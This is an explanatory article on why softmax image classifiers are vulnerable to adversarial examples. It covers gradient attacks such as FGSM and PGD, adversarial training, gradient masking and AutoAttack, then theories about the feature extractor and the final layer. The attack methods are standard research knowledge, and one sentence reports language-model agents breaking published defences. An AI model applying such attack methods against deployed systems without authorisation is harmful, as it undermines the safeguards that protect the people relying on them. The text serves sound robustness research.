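# Why softmax image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether changing the classifier's geometry helps

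## Adversarial examples and the parts of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Since the early 2010s the best ones have been neural networks, whose internal weights are learned from large collections of labelled images. Such a network can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on a copy whose pixel values have been changed by amounts too small to see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) looks back on a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations, and researchers still don't agree on where in the network the weakness comes from.

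### The parts of the network

Most image classifiers share a layout. All the layers before the last one form the feature extractor, g. It turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), the feature vector. The last layer is linear, meaning that it computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the features:

z = W g(x) + b

The scores in z are the logits. The matrix W has one row per class, and row w_k is the class vector of class k. The logit of class k is w_k · g(x) plus a constant b_k, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. In AlexNet, a well-known early network for classifying ImageNet photographs, g(x) has 4,096 entries and W has 1,000 rows, one for each class.

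A softmax then turns the K logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y:

L(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 2, 1 and 0.

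| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| truck | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so removing it from a trained network would not change any prediction. If it contributes to the vulnerability, it must do so through the training loss. As Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but multiplying the three logits above by ten raises the cat's probability to 0.99995 and cuts its loss to about 0.00005 without changing the prediction.

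### What counts as a small change

Put the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and write δ for the change to the image. Then x + δ is an adversarial example for x if it is still a valid image, the network gives it a class other than the correct one, and the size of δ is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. "Size" needs a norm, and two are common:

- the l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line length of the change;
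- the l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ_i|, the biggest change to any single value.

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The usual l-infinity budget there is 8/255, which lets an attacker change every value in an image by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale in which computers store images. A red value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The usual l2 budget on the same images is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, far over that budget, but an attacker with the l2 budget can change a single value by half its range. A classifier that resists one kind of change therefore may not resist the other.

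Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, no sensible classifier should react to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times that size, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that even simple detectors can identify images altered that much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but they think a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The detection objection matters little for finding the cause of the vulnerability, because whether a detector could identify an altered image has no bearing on why the classifier misclassifies it.

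### How researchers found them

The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces attacks of this kind back to 1988, and attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently came up with using an optimiser to search for the change to the input, and later work builds on this method.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 paper that went online four years later, describes attacks on classifiers that output a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other. The algorithm starts from a real example and changes it step by step to lower that number. If the altered example moves more than a set distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The attack made a linear support vector machine (a classifier that draws one flat boundary between two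 classes) classify a handwritten 3 as a 7, though the altered picture only weakly resembled a 7. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and showed the effect in deep networks. They looked for the smallest change, in the l2 norm, that would make the network output a wrong label of their choice. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they used a standard optimiser to trade off the size of the change against the loss for the chosen label. This method found an adversarial example for every sample they tried. AlexNet classified a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches after changes averaging about 0.0065 per pixel value. The direction of a change matters much more than its size,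 as they showed with a control on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits. Optimised changes averaging 0.058 made a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Those searches were slow. Goodfellow and colleagues, who suspected that networks behave almost linearly over such short distances, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

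x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The attack keeps only the gradient's signs and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this gradient in one forward pass and one backward pass.

One step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

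x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

The projection Π clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps the result a valid image. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. For an l2 budget, each step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. Taking many steps makes the attack considerably stronger than taking one. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack correctly classified 56.1% of test images after a single step and 45.8% after twenty PGD steps.

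Both attacks need the gradient, and therefore the network's weights. This is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defence. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The defender may keep secret only things like random numbers drawn afresh for each image. Hiding the weights gives limited protection anyway, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on different images, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

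### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the perturbation budget, ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the measure. Strictly, it should be based on the worst allowed change to each image, but nobody can usually compute that. Any actual attack may miss some adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. The figure also applies only to one value of ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) changed ε from its customary value in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the l2 ranking.

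Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, with θ standing for all the weights of the network and E for the average over training images:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the results before attacking the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had done something similar with the one-step attack, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network trained that way overfits to the one-step images and remains vulnerable to PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate on unaltered images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it was 87.3% accurate on unaltered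 images and 45.8% accurate under attack at 8/255. Later variants do better. NIST still lists the method among the most promising mitigations, with the lost accuracy as one of its limitations.

### When a defence only looks strong

Gradient masking occurs when a defence stops an attack without making the network harder to fool. If the loss is flat or jagged around an image, the gradient gives the attack no useful direction, even though adversarial examples are as close as before. Biggio and colleagues found an early case, in which their neural networks seemed far more robust than their support vector machines because the attack's gradient descent stopped in flat regions. The attack succeeded once they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files. A softmax that puts nearly all its probability on one class can also mask the gradient in this way.

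*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. The paper also lists warning signs of masked gradients, such as one-step attacks beating repeated ones, attacks without gradients beating attacks with them, and attacks sometimes failing even with no limit on the change.

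The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence under test. Such attacks are hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their creators had already tested with adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. That conclusion is now dated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that a language-model agent working alone broke 13% of the real defences in their collection, and that a stronger model broke 21%. Both results used models available in March 2025.

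Most researchers who want a fixed test that needs no tuning use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises a loss built from differences between logits, which is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on AutoAttack, and they invite adaptive attacks as a further check because a defence can overfit to any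 fixed test.

### Two families of defence, and the question of fault

A classifier-side defence changes the final layer, the coding of the classes, the loss that shapes the features, or the decision rule. For example, Verma and Swami's 2019 design, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, gives each class a codeword from an error-correcting code instead of a single output. This is meant to preserve the label when a few outputs are corrupted. An input-side defence leaves the classifier unchanged and transforms, cleans or adds noise to the image before it reaches the classifier. A typical example in Athalye and colleagues' paper is a denoising filter that returns nearly the same image, ideally without the attacker's change. Adversarial training fits neither family because it changes the weights of the whole network but not its architecture.

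Whether changing the classifier can help depends on which part of the network is at fault, and the notation makes that fairly exact. In feature space the boundary between the predicted class y and a rival class j is flat, and its distance from g(x) is (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂. The smallest such distance over all rivals is the feature margin. The input margin is the size of the smallest image change that alters the prediction. The two are connected by the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, Lip(g), an upper bound on how far the features can move per unit of change in the image:

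input margin ≥ feature margin / Lip(g)

An image can therefore be easy to attack because a class boundary is close to its features, or because the feature extractor turns small changes in the image into large changes in the features. Neither the feature margin nor Lip(g) is very informative alone, because doubling every feature and halving every class vector doubles both without changing any prediction.

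Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for AlexNet layer by layer. The final layer can stretch a change at most fourfold. The bounds for the seven layers beneath it range from 2.75 to 11 and, leaving normalisation steps aside, multiply to about 198,000. This is only weak evidence that the feature extractor is to blame, because each bound is a worst case for one layer alone, and a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. The same paper also shows that a linear layer with a softmax can be fragile on its own when its inputs are pixels. Such a classifier failed on every MNIST training image after changes averaging 0.062, hardly more than the 0.058 that defeated the deeper network. A very heavy penalty on the weights raised the figure to 0.14, but the classifier then got 20% of unaltered test images wrong. It is much less clear how much such a layer adds to a network's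 vulnerability when its inputs are learned features, and whether a final layer with a different geometry would add less.

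## Theories of why small image changes move a network's features so far

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are fragile for the same reason as linear classifiers on raw pixels. Much of the later theory is either an extension of their argument or an objection to it.

### Many small changes that add up

Adding a change δ to an image x with n pixel values turns a weighted sum w · x into w · x + w · δ. If each entry of δ can be at most ε in size, the fast gradient sign method raises the sum as far as possible by giving every entry size ε and the same sign as its weight. Every term of w · δ is then positive, and if the weights have average size m, the total is εmn. The effect on the sum therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the limit ε on each pixel's change stays the same.

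Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise has zero average effect on any weighted sum. Its typical effect is also small, because most of the terms cancel. If every weight has size m and every entry of δ is ε or −ε at random, the change in the sum has a standard deviation of about εm√n. A 224-by-224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the standard deviation is about 0.015.

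| Change to the image | Formula | Effect on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Signs match the weights | εmn | 5.90 |
| Signs are random | εm√n | 0.015 |

Both changes alter every pixel value by the same amount, but the first has 388 times the effect. Unequal weights lower this ratio, to about 310 if the weights are normally distributed.

Extending this argument to deep networks is less rigorous. Designers favour nearly linear units because they make training easier. The most common, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack, which is exact only for linear models, as evidence that whole networks are nearly linear too. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits, the attack raised the error of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training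 the deeper network on random noise of the same size left its error under attack between 86% and 91%. Adversarial training cut that error to 17.9%.

On this account, the vulnerability comes from every linear part of the network, including both the feature extractor and the final layer. However, an attacker can achieve far more through the pixels than through the final layer's features. AlexNet's final layer sums 4,096 features, so an aligned change has only 64 times the effect of a random one, and an attacker cannot set those features freely.

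### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that w · x also grows with n, so the attacker's effect relative to the original score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies n by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a change of l2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. They also built a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier's output doesn't depend on the noise, so an attacker can change it only by repainting the right half,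 which people would also see as a change of class.

I think this objection succeeds only in part: enlarging a digit preserves the match between the weights and the image.

When the weights are unrelated to the image, w · x grows only in proportion to √n, so the attacker's advantage increases with dimension.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary. They compare it with the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose mean image is closest and whose weight vector runs from one mean to the other. Let φ be the angle between that vector and the weight vector of the classifier under study. If the boundary passes midway between the two means, its distance from each mean is half the distance between them, multiplied by cos φ. Tilting the boundary towards a direction in which the images hardly vary brings it close to the data but barely reduces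 accuracy. In one of their examples, the variance of the images is a million times smaller along one direction than along another, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predictions.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on the 28-by-28 digits by varying only the regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. The angle φ ranged from 4.8% of a right angle under the heaviest penalty to 92% under the lightest. At 92%, the boundary is about an eighth of its maximum possible distance from the average digit. Linear classifiers with the same 784 inputs can therefore differ greatly in vulnerability. Because the lightest penalties also raised the error on ordinary test digits, they attributed strong adversarial examples to overfitting.

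In these experiments, the vulnerability comes from a badly fitted linear layer, and low-variance directions in the data make the bad fit possible. But the penalty helped only when the layer took pixels as input. Tanay and Griffin also whitened the images, a linear rescaling that gives every direction the same variance, and then trained the classifier with whatever penalty gave the best accuracy. It misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, yet changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ flipped its predictions, partly because whitening had magnified rounding errors. Whitening acts here as a crude feature extractor with an enormous Lipschitz constant, and regularising the layer above it cannot remove the resulting sensitivity to small changes.

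Tanay and Griffin suspected that something similar happens in deep networks but had no effective way to regularise them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Where the boundary curves

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured how the decision boundaries of two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, curve. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary and computed the boundary's curvature there in every direction. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, which were largely the same across images. They then took the 200 most curved shared directions and measured how much of a given image change lies within them. The table gives the length of that part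 as a share of the length of the whole change.

| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Random noise scores about 0.25, the value expected by chance (√(200/3,072)). Attacks score far above this, while differences between real images score well below it. Images therefore vary unusually little along the directions that attacks exploit. This is consistent with boundary tilting, but the correlation does not show that curvature causes the vulnerability. The curvature must come from the feature extractor, because class boundaries are flat in feature space.

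Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) extended this analysis in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* and concluded that networks classify ordinary images using the same directions along which they are vulnerable. In one example, adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of streaks changed NiN's prediction from bird to frog. The class scores responded to such patterns in much the same way whatever else the image contained. If networks generally rely on these directions, overfitting can't fully explain the vulnerability, because a network that ignored them would lose accuracy.

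### Networks that nobody has trained

Some of the best-established results concern networks with random weights. In the simplest case, the output is the sign of w · x, where w is a random weight vector and x is an image with n pixel values. Then |w · x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, so the distance from x to the boundary, |w · x|/‖w‖, is about ‖x‖/√n, which is the root mean square of the pixel values. A change spread over the whole image can therefore reverse the sign of the output even if its total l2 norm is only about the size of one typical pixel value.

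Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the same scaling holds for random ReLU networks whose layers shrink sharply, and that following the gradient finds the change. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, relaxed the condition on the widths and showed that the result holds because the network behaves like a random linear function around a typical input, where its gradient hardly changes over the distance an attack covers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the width condition.

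Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that small adversarial changes exist for them but gave no way to find one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of constant length finds such a change and flips the output. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

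| Theorem | Layers | Condition on width | Activation | l2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected | shrinks sharply at each layer | ReLU | ‖x‖/√n |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected | no exponential gaps between layers | ReLU | ‖x‖/√n |
| Daniely | convolutional | none on relative widths | ReLU | at most ‖x‖/√c, for c input channels |
| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | convolutional | limited growth between layers | smooth, so not ReLU | ‖x‖/√n |

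All four theorems assume a fixed depth. Some limit on depth is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently deep random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so an attacker can't flip its output. Both convolutional theorems also assume many channels at every position, including in the input, whereas a colour photograph has three.

These networks are untrained and have a single output with no softmax, so vulnerability does not require softmax training. Such training may still make networks more vulnerable, and trained networks may be vulnerable for other reasons. Daniely and Schacham offer a little evidence that the scaling also holds for trained networks. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, on images scaled to length 28. The theory predicts adversarial changes of length about 1, and for most images they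 found an adversarial change a few units long.

In these theorems, the feature extractor is not obviously the cause of the vulnerability. In the 2026 proof, a random convolution stretches its input by at most a constant factor, so the features do not move unusually far. But the final weight vector is unrelated to the features and nearly perpendicular to them, which makes the feature margin tiny compared with the length of the feature vector. Training the final layer relates its weights to the features, so the theorems apply less well to trained networks than their generality suggests.

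### Decisions that rest on too few directions

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out a gap in the linear explanation. Even the best possible classifier withstands random noise better than a deliberate attack, so a ratio like 388 cannot explain why networks are more fragile than they need to be. They argue that a network bases its decision on a small part of the information that separates the classes, so an attacker has to change only that part.

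Their first theorem concerns n random points in n dimensions, each in its own class, and a network whose score is 1 for a point's own class and 0 for all the others. The points lie about √(2n) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates any change up to about half that distance, which is 274 for n = 150,528. The network fails after a change whose length does not grow with n. The proof treats the layers as linear. The score for one class must be zero at the n − 1 other points, which span all but one of the dimensions, so the score can depend only on the remaining direction. A random point of length 388 typically extends about one unit along that direction.

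Gao and colleagues attribute this fragility to the network as a whole, but in the linear case it can be traced to the final layer. The nearest-point classifier is also linear, with the points themselves as its class vectors, so two linear classifiers with identical inputs differ enormously in robustness only because of their class vectors. The fragile one's class vectors result from requiring scores of exactly 0 and 1, which cross-entropy does not require. Random points with one class each also differ greatly from photographs. Later theorems in the paper cover nonlinear networks and far more points, and Gao and colleagues report that experiments on trained networks, including ImageNet ones, match the theory.

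### What gradient descent prefers

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that deep networks can represent robust functions but that ordinary training does not require them to. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can lead networks away from robust functions. They studied two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy). The training examples all have length √n and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

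A robust network exists for such data that gives each example its own hidden neuron, and flipping its answer takes a change of order √n. Gradient descent with very small steps doesn't lead to this network. Once it classifies every example correctly, it moves towards solutions to the problem of giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side with the smallest possible weights. Sharing a neuron among many examples does this with less total weight than using separate neurons, but it also makes all the examples vulnerable along the same direction. That direction is the sum of all m training examples, with those of one class counted as negative. A change of length about √(n/m) along it flips the network's answer on every example. If m grows in proportion to n, that length stays constant.

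The same change works on every network this training can produce, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The proof covers at most about n/3 training examples, where n is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, that limit is about 1,000, but the dataset has 50,000 training images. In experiments with datasets much larger than n, Vardi and colleagues found that the same small change still flipped almost all the labels.

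*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the training process itself in a similar setting. The data form k clusters with perpendicular centres of length √n, divided between two classes of similar size. Starting from small random weights, gradient descent turns each hidden neuron into an average of the cluster centres of one class, and a change of order √(n/k) is then enough to make the network misclassify an input. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand changes of order √n, which are about ten times larger when there are 100 clusters. Li and colleagues trained only the hidden layer and kept the output weights fixed, so the vulnerability arises entirely in the feature extractor.

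The coarse labels contribute to the vulnerability, though. Li and colleagues proved that a network trained to name the cluster instead of the class learns the separate features and becomes as robust as the data allow. Finer labels also improved robustness in their experiments on real images. Both proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer and data that are nearly or exactly perpendicular, but photographs are much more similar to one another.

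### Whether high dimension makes it unavoidable

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that the cause lies in the data. If they are right, no redesign of the network would help. In their model, each class is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the two centres are a small distance 2a apart, and the classifier is the flat boundary halfway between them. In three dimensions the balls would overlap almost completely, and the classifier would do little better than guessing. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so nearly every point falls on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of about a.

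For points spread evenly through the balls, Sutton and colleagues prove three bounds:

- share of points classified correctly ≥ 1 − ½(1 − a²)^(n/2)
- share that some change of length r can flip ≥ 1 − ½(1 − (r − a)²)^(n/2)
- chance that a random change of length up to r causes an error ≤ (1 − (a/(1 + r))²)^(n/2)

With a = 0.05, r = 0.1 and 3,072 input values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the classifier is right at least 98.9% of the time, an attacker can change the prediction for at least 98.9% of points, and a random change causes an error at most 4.2% of the time. Real networks show the same combination. In tests on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, random changes ten times as large as a successful attack mostly left the prediction the same.

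The bounds depend heavily on how evenly the data are spread. Sutton and colleagues allow the data's density to be up to Aⁿ times the uniform density, but this factor also multiplies the error terms. With a = 0.05, the accuracy bound improves as the dimension n grows only if A is below about 1.0013. At A = 1.01 and n = 3,072, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Natural images are unlikely to meet such a condition, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other and most arrangements of pixel values look like static. Even the MNIST 3s and 7s that Tanay and Griffin analysed do not vary at all in about 145 of their 784 directions, so they have no density of the required kind. Daniely and Schacham raise a more basic objection to arguments that hold for every possible classifier. They argue that people recognise these images without being fooled by the same tiny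 changes, so a robust classifier must exist.

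## Theories of what the final linear layer and softmax contribute

Random networks are vulnerable even without a softmax, but in trained classifiers the softmax and the linear layer before it may add to the problem. Both are simple enough that much of their effect can be worked out in a few lines of algebra.

### What the softmax can change

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't affect which label a trained network gives an image, even an attacked one. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) therefore ignores it when calculating how large a change to the image a network can withstand.

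Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) subtracts the average from the logits and treats the result as a vector with one entry per class. The vector's direction determines the ranking of the classes, and its length determines how concentrated the probabilities are. If the direction favours the wrong class, increasing the length only makes the classifier more confident in that class.

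The softmax can therefore matter only through the weights learned in training, the network's confidence scores, and the gradients used in attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example involving the gradients. A linear classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. Suppose the input is (0, −1), class 1 is correct, and the attacker can move the input by an l2 distance of at most 0.8.

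| Change to the input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 3 |

The change (0, 0.8) raises the cross-entropy as much as the budget allows, but the prediction stays correct. An attacker who tries to raise one rival class's logit above the correct class's finds the change in the last row and succeeds. The boundary is the same in both cases, so a poor choice of loss can make a classifier look more robust than it is. This is one reason AutoAttack also uses a loss built from logit differences.

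### The distance to a class boundary

The network is undecided between classes i and j where their logits are equal:

(w_i − w_j) · g(x) + b_i − b_j = 0

The feature vectors that satisfy this equation form a flat boundary perpendicular to w_i − w_j. Moving the features a distance t straight towards it shrinks the gap between the two logits by t‖w_i − w_j‖. The gap reaches zero at the distance

|(w_i − w_j) · g(x) + b_i − b_j| / ‖w_i − w_j‖

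The feature margin is the distance from the feature vector to the decision boundary between the predicted class i and its nearest rival j. If the class vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the feature vector is (3, 1) and there are no biases, the logits are 3 and 1 and the margin is 2/√2, or about 1.41.

The formula depends only on the differences between class vectors. Adding (100, 100) to both vectors in the example makes them almost parallel but does not move the boundary. The angle between two class vectors is therefore weak evidence about robustness unless something fixes their common part.

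### Nearest centroids and unbounded cones

Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, describe the same decision rule in terms of distances. They prove that for a final layer with no biases, K classes and at least K − 1 features, there are K points c_1, …, c_K, all equally far from the origin, such that the network always chooses the class whose point is nearest to g(x). They call these points centroids.

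The proof sets c_k = w_k + v, with the same vector v for every class. This adds v · g(x) to every logit and so changes no prediction. If v makes all the centroids equally long, then in the expansion

‖g(x) − c_k‖² = ‖g(x)‖² − 2 c_k · g(x) + ‖c_k‖²

the first and last terms are the same for every class. The nearest centroid is then the one with the largest c_k · g(x), which belongs to the class with the largest logit. A suitable v has to satisfy ‖w_1 + v‖² = ‖w_k + v‖² for every other class, or

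2(w_1 − w_k) · v = ‖w_k‖² − ‖w_1‖²,  k = 2, …, K

These K − 1 linear equations have a solution whenever the differences w_1 − w_k are linearly independent. Hess and colleagues omit this condition and give the right-hand side the wrong sign, but the theorem still holds for nearly all choices of weights. The point −v is the centre of a sphere through all the class vectors. For example, three points in a plane lie on a common circle unless they lie on a line.

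For the class vectors in the next table, the circle's centre is (0.5, −0.5), so v = (−0.5, 0.5). The feature vector is (1, 1).

| Class | Class vector | Logit | Centroid | Squared distance to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −2 | (−1.5, −0.5) | 8.5 |

The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The k-means clustering algorithm alternates between assigning points to their nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of its points, but the theorem covers only the assignment step. The centroids here come from the class vectors and need not lie near any image's features. For example, they may have negative entries, while the outputs of a ReLU are never negative.

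The centroids are also not unique. When there are more than K − 1 features, any vector perpendicular to all the differences between class vectors can be added to v without changing any prediction, and this can move the centroids arbitrarily far. In AlexNet, which has 4,096 features and 1,000 classes, v can change in this way along at least 3,097 dimensions. The distance from an image's features to its centroid is therefore not a fixed property of how the network classifies.

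If the final linear layer has no biases, multiplying the feature vector g(x) by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number, so the predicted class stays the same. Each class region is therefore a cone that starts at the origin and extends outward without limit. Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, tested this in trained networks with biases, most of them close to zero. They moved correctly classified feature vectors to the origin in 100 equal steps and recorded the first step at which the label changed. The average was above 98 in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, and 90 in the other, a small transformer on ImageNet.

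### Confidence far from the training data

Lengthening a feature vector inside its cone widens the gap between the winning logit and every other logit, so the winner's probability approaches 1. The softmax therefore gives its most confident predictions for extremely long feature vectors, even if no training image produced a similar one.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for the network's input. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits are αVx + a for some fixed matrix V and vector a. Their differences grow in proportion to α, so one class's probability tends to 1. This holds for almost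 every x, provided that no region's V has two identical rows. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help because the differences still grow without limit. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points, so every class gets a probability of about 1/K far from all of those points.

Zou, Su and colleagues point out in *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that if there are more features than classes, the features can move any distance in some directions without changing the probabilities. They conjecture that this makes adversarial examples nearly universal, meaning that for almost any two images of different classes, an imperceptible change to one would give it the features of the other, except in directions that the final layer ignores.

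They offer no proof, and the feature-margin formula gives a reason for doubt. Moving in an ignored direction changes neither the logit differences nor the distance to any boundary. An unbounded region gives the attacker more points to aim for, but the nearest one is no closer. Hein and colleagues call adversarial examples a related but different problem. Their theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded, and adversarial examples lie close to ordinary images. Unbounded confidence helps explain why a network can assign such high confidence to a wrong label, but not why the boundary is near.

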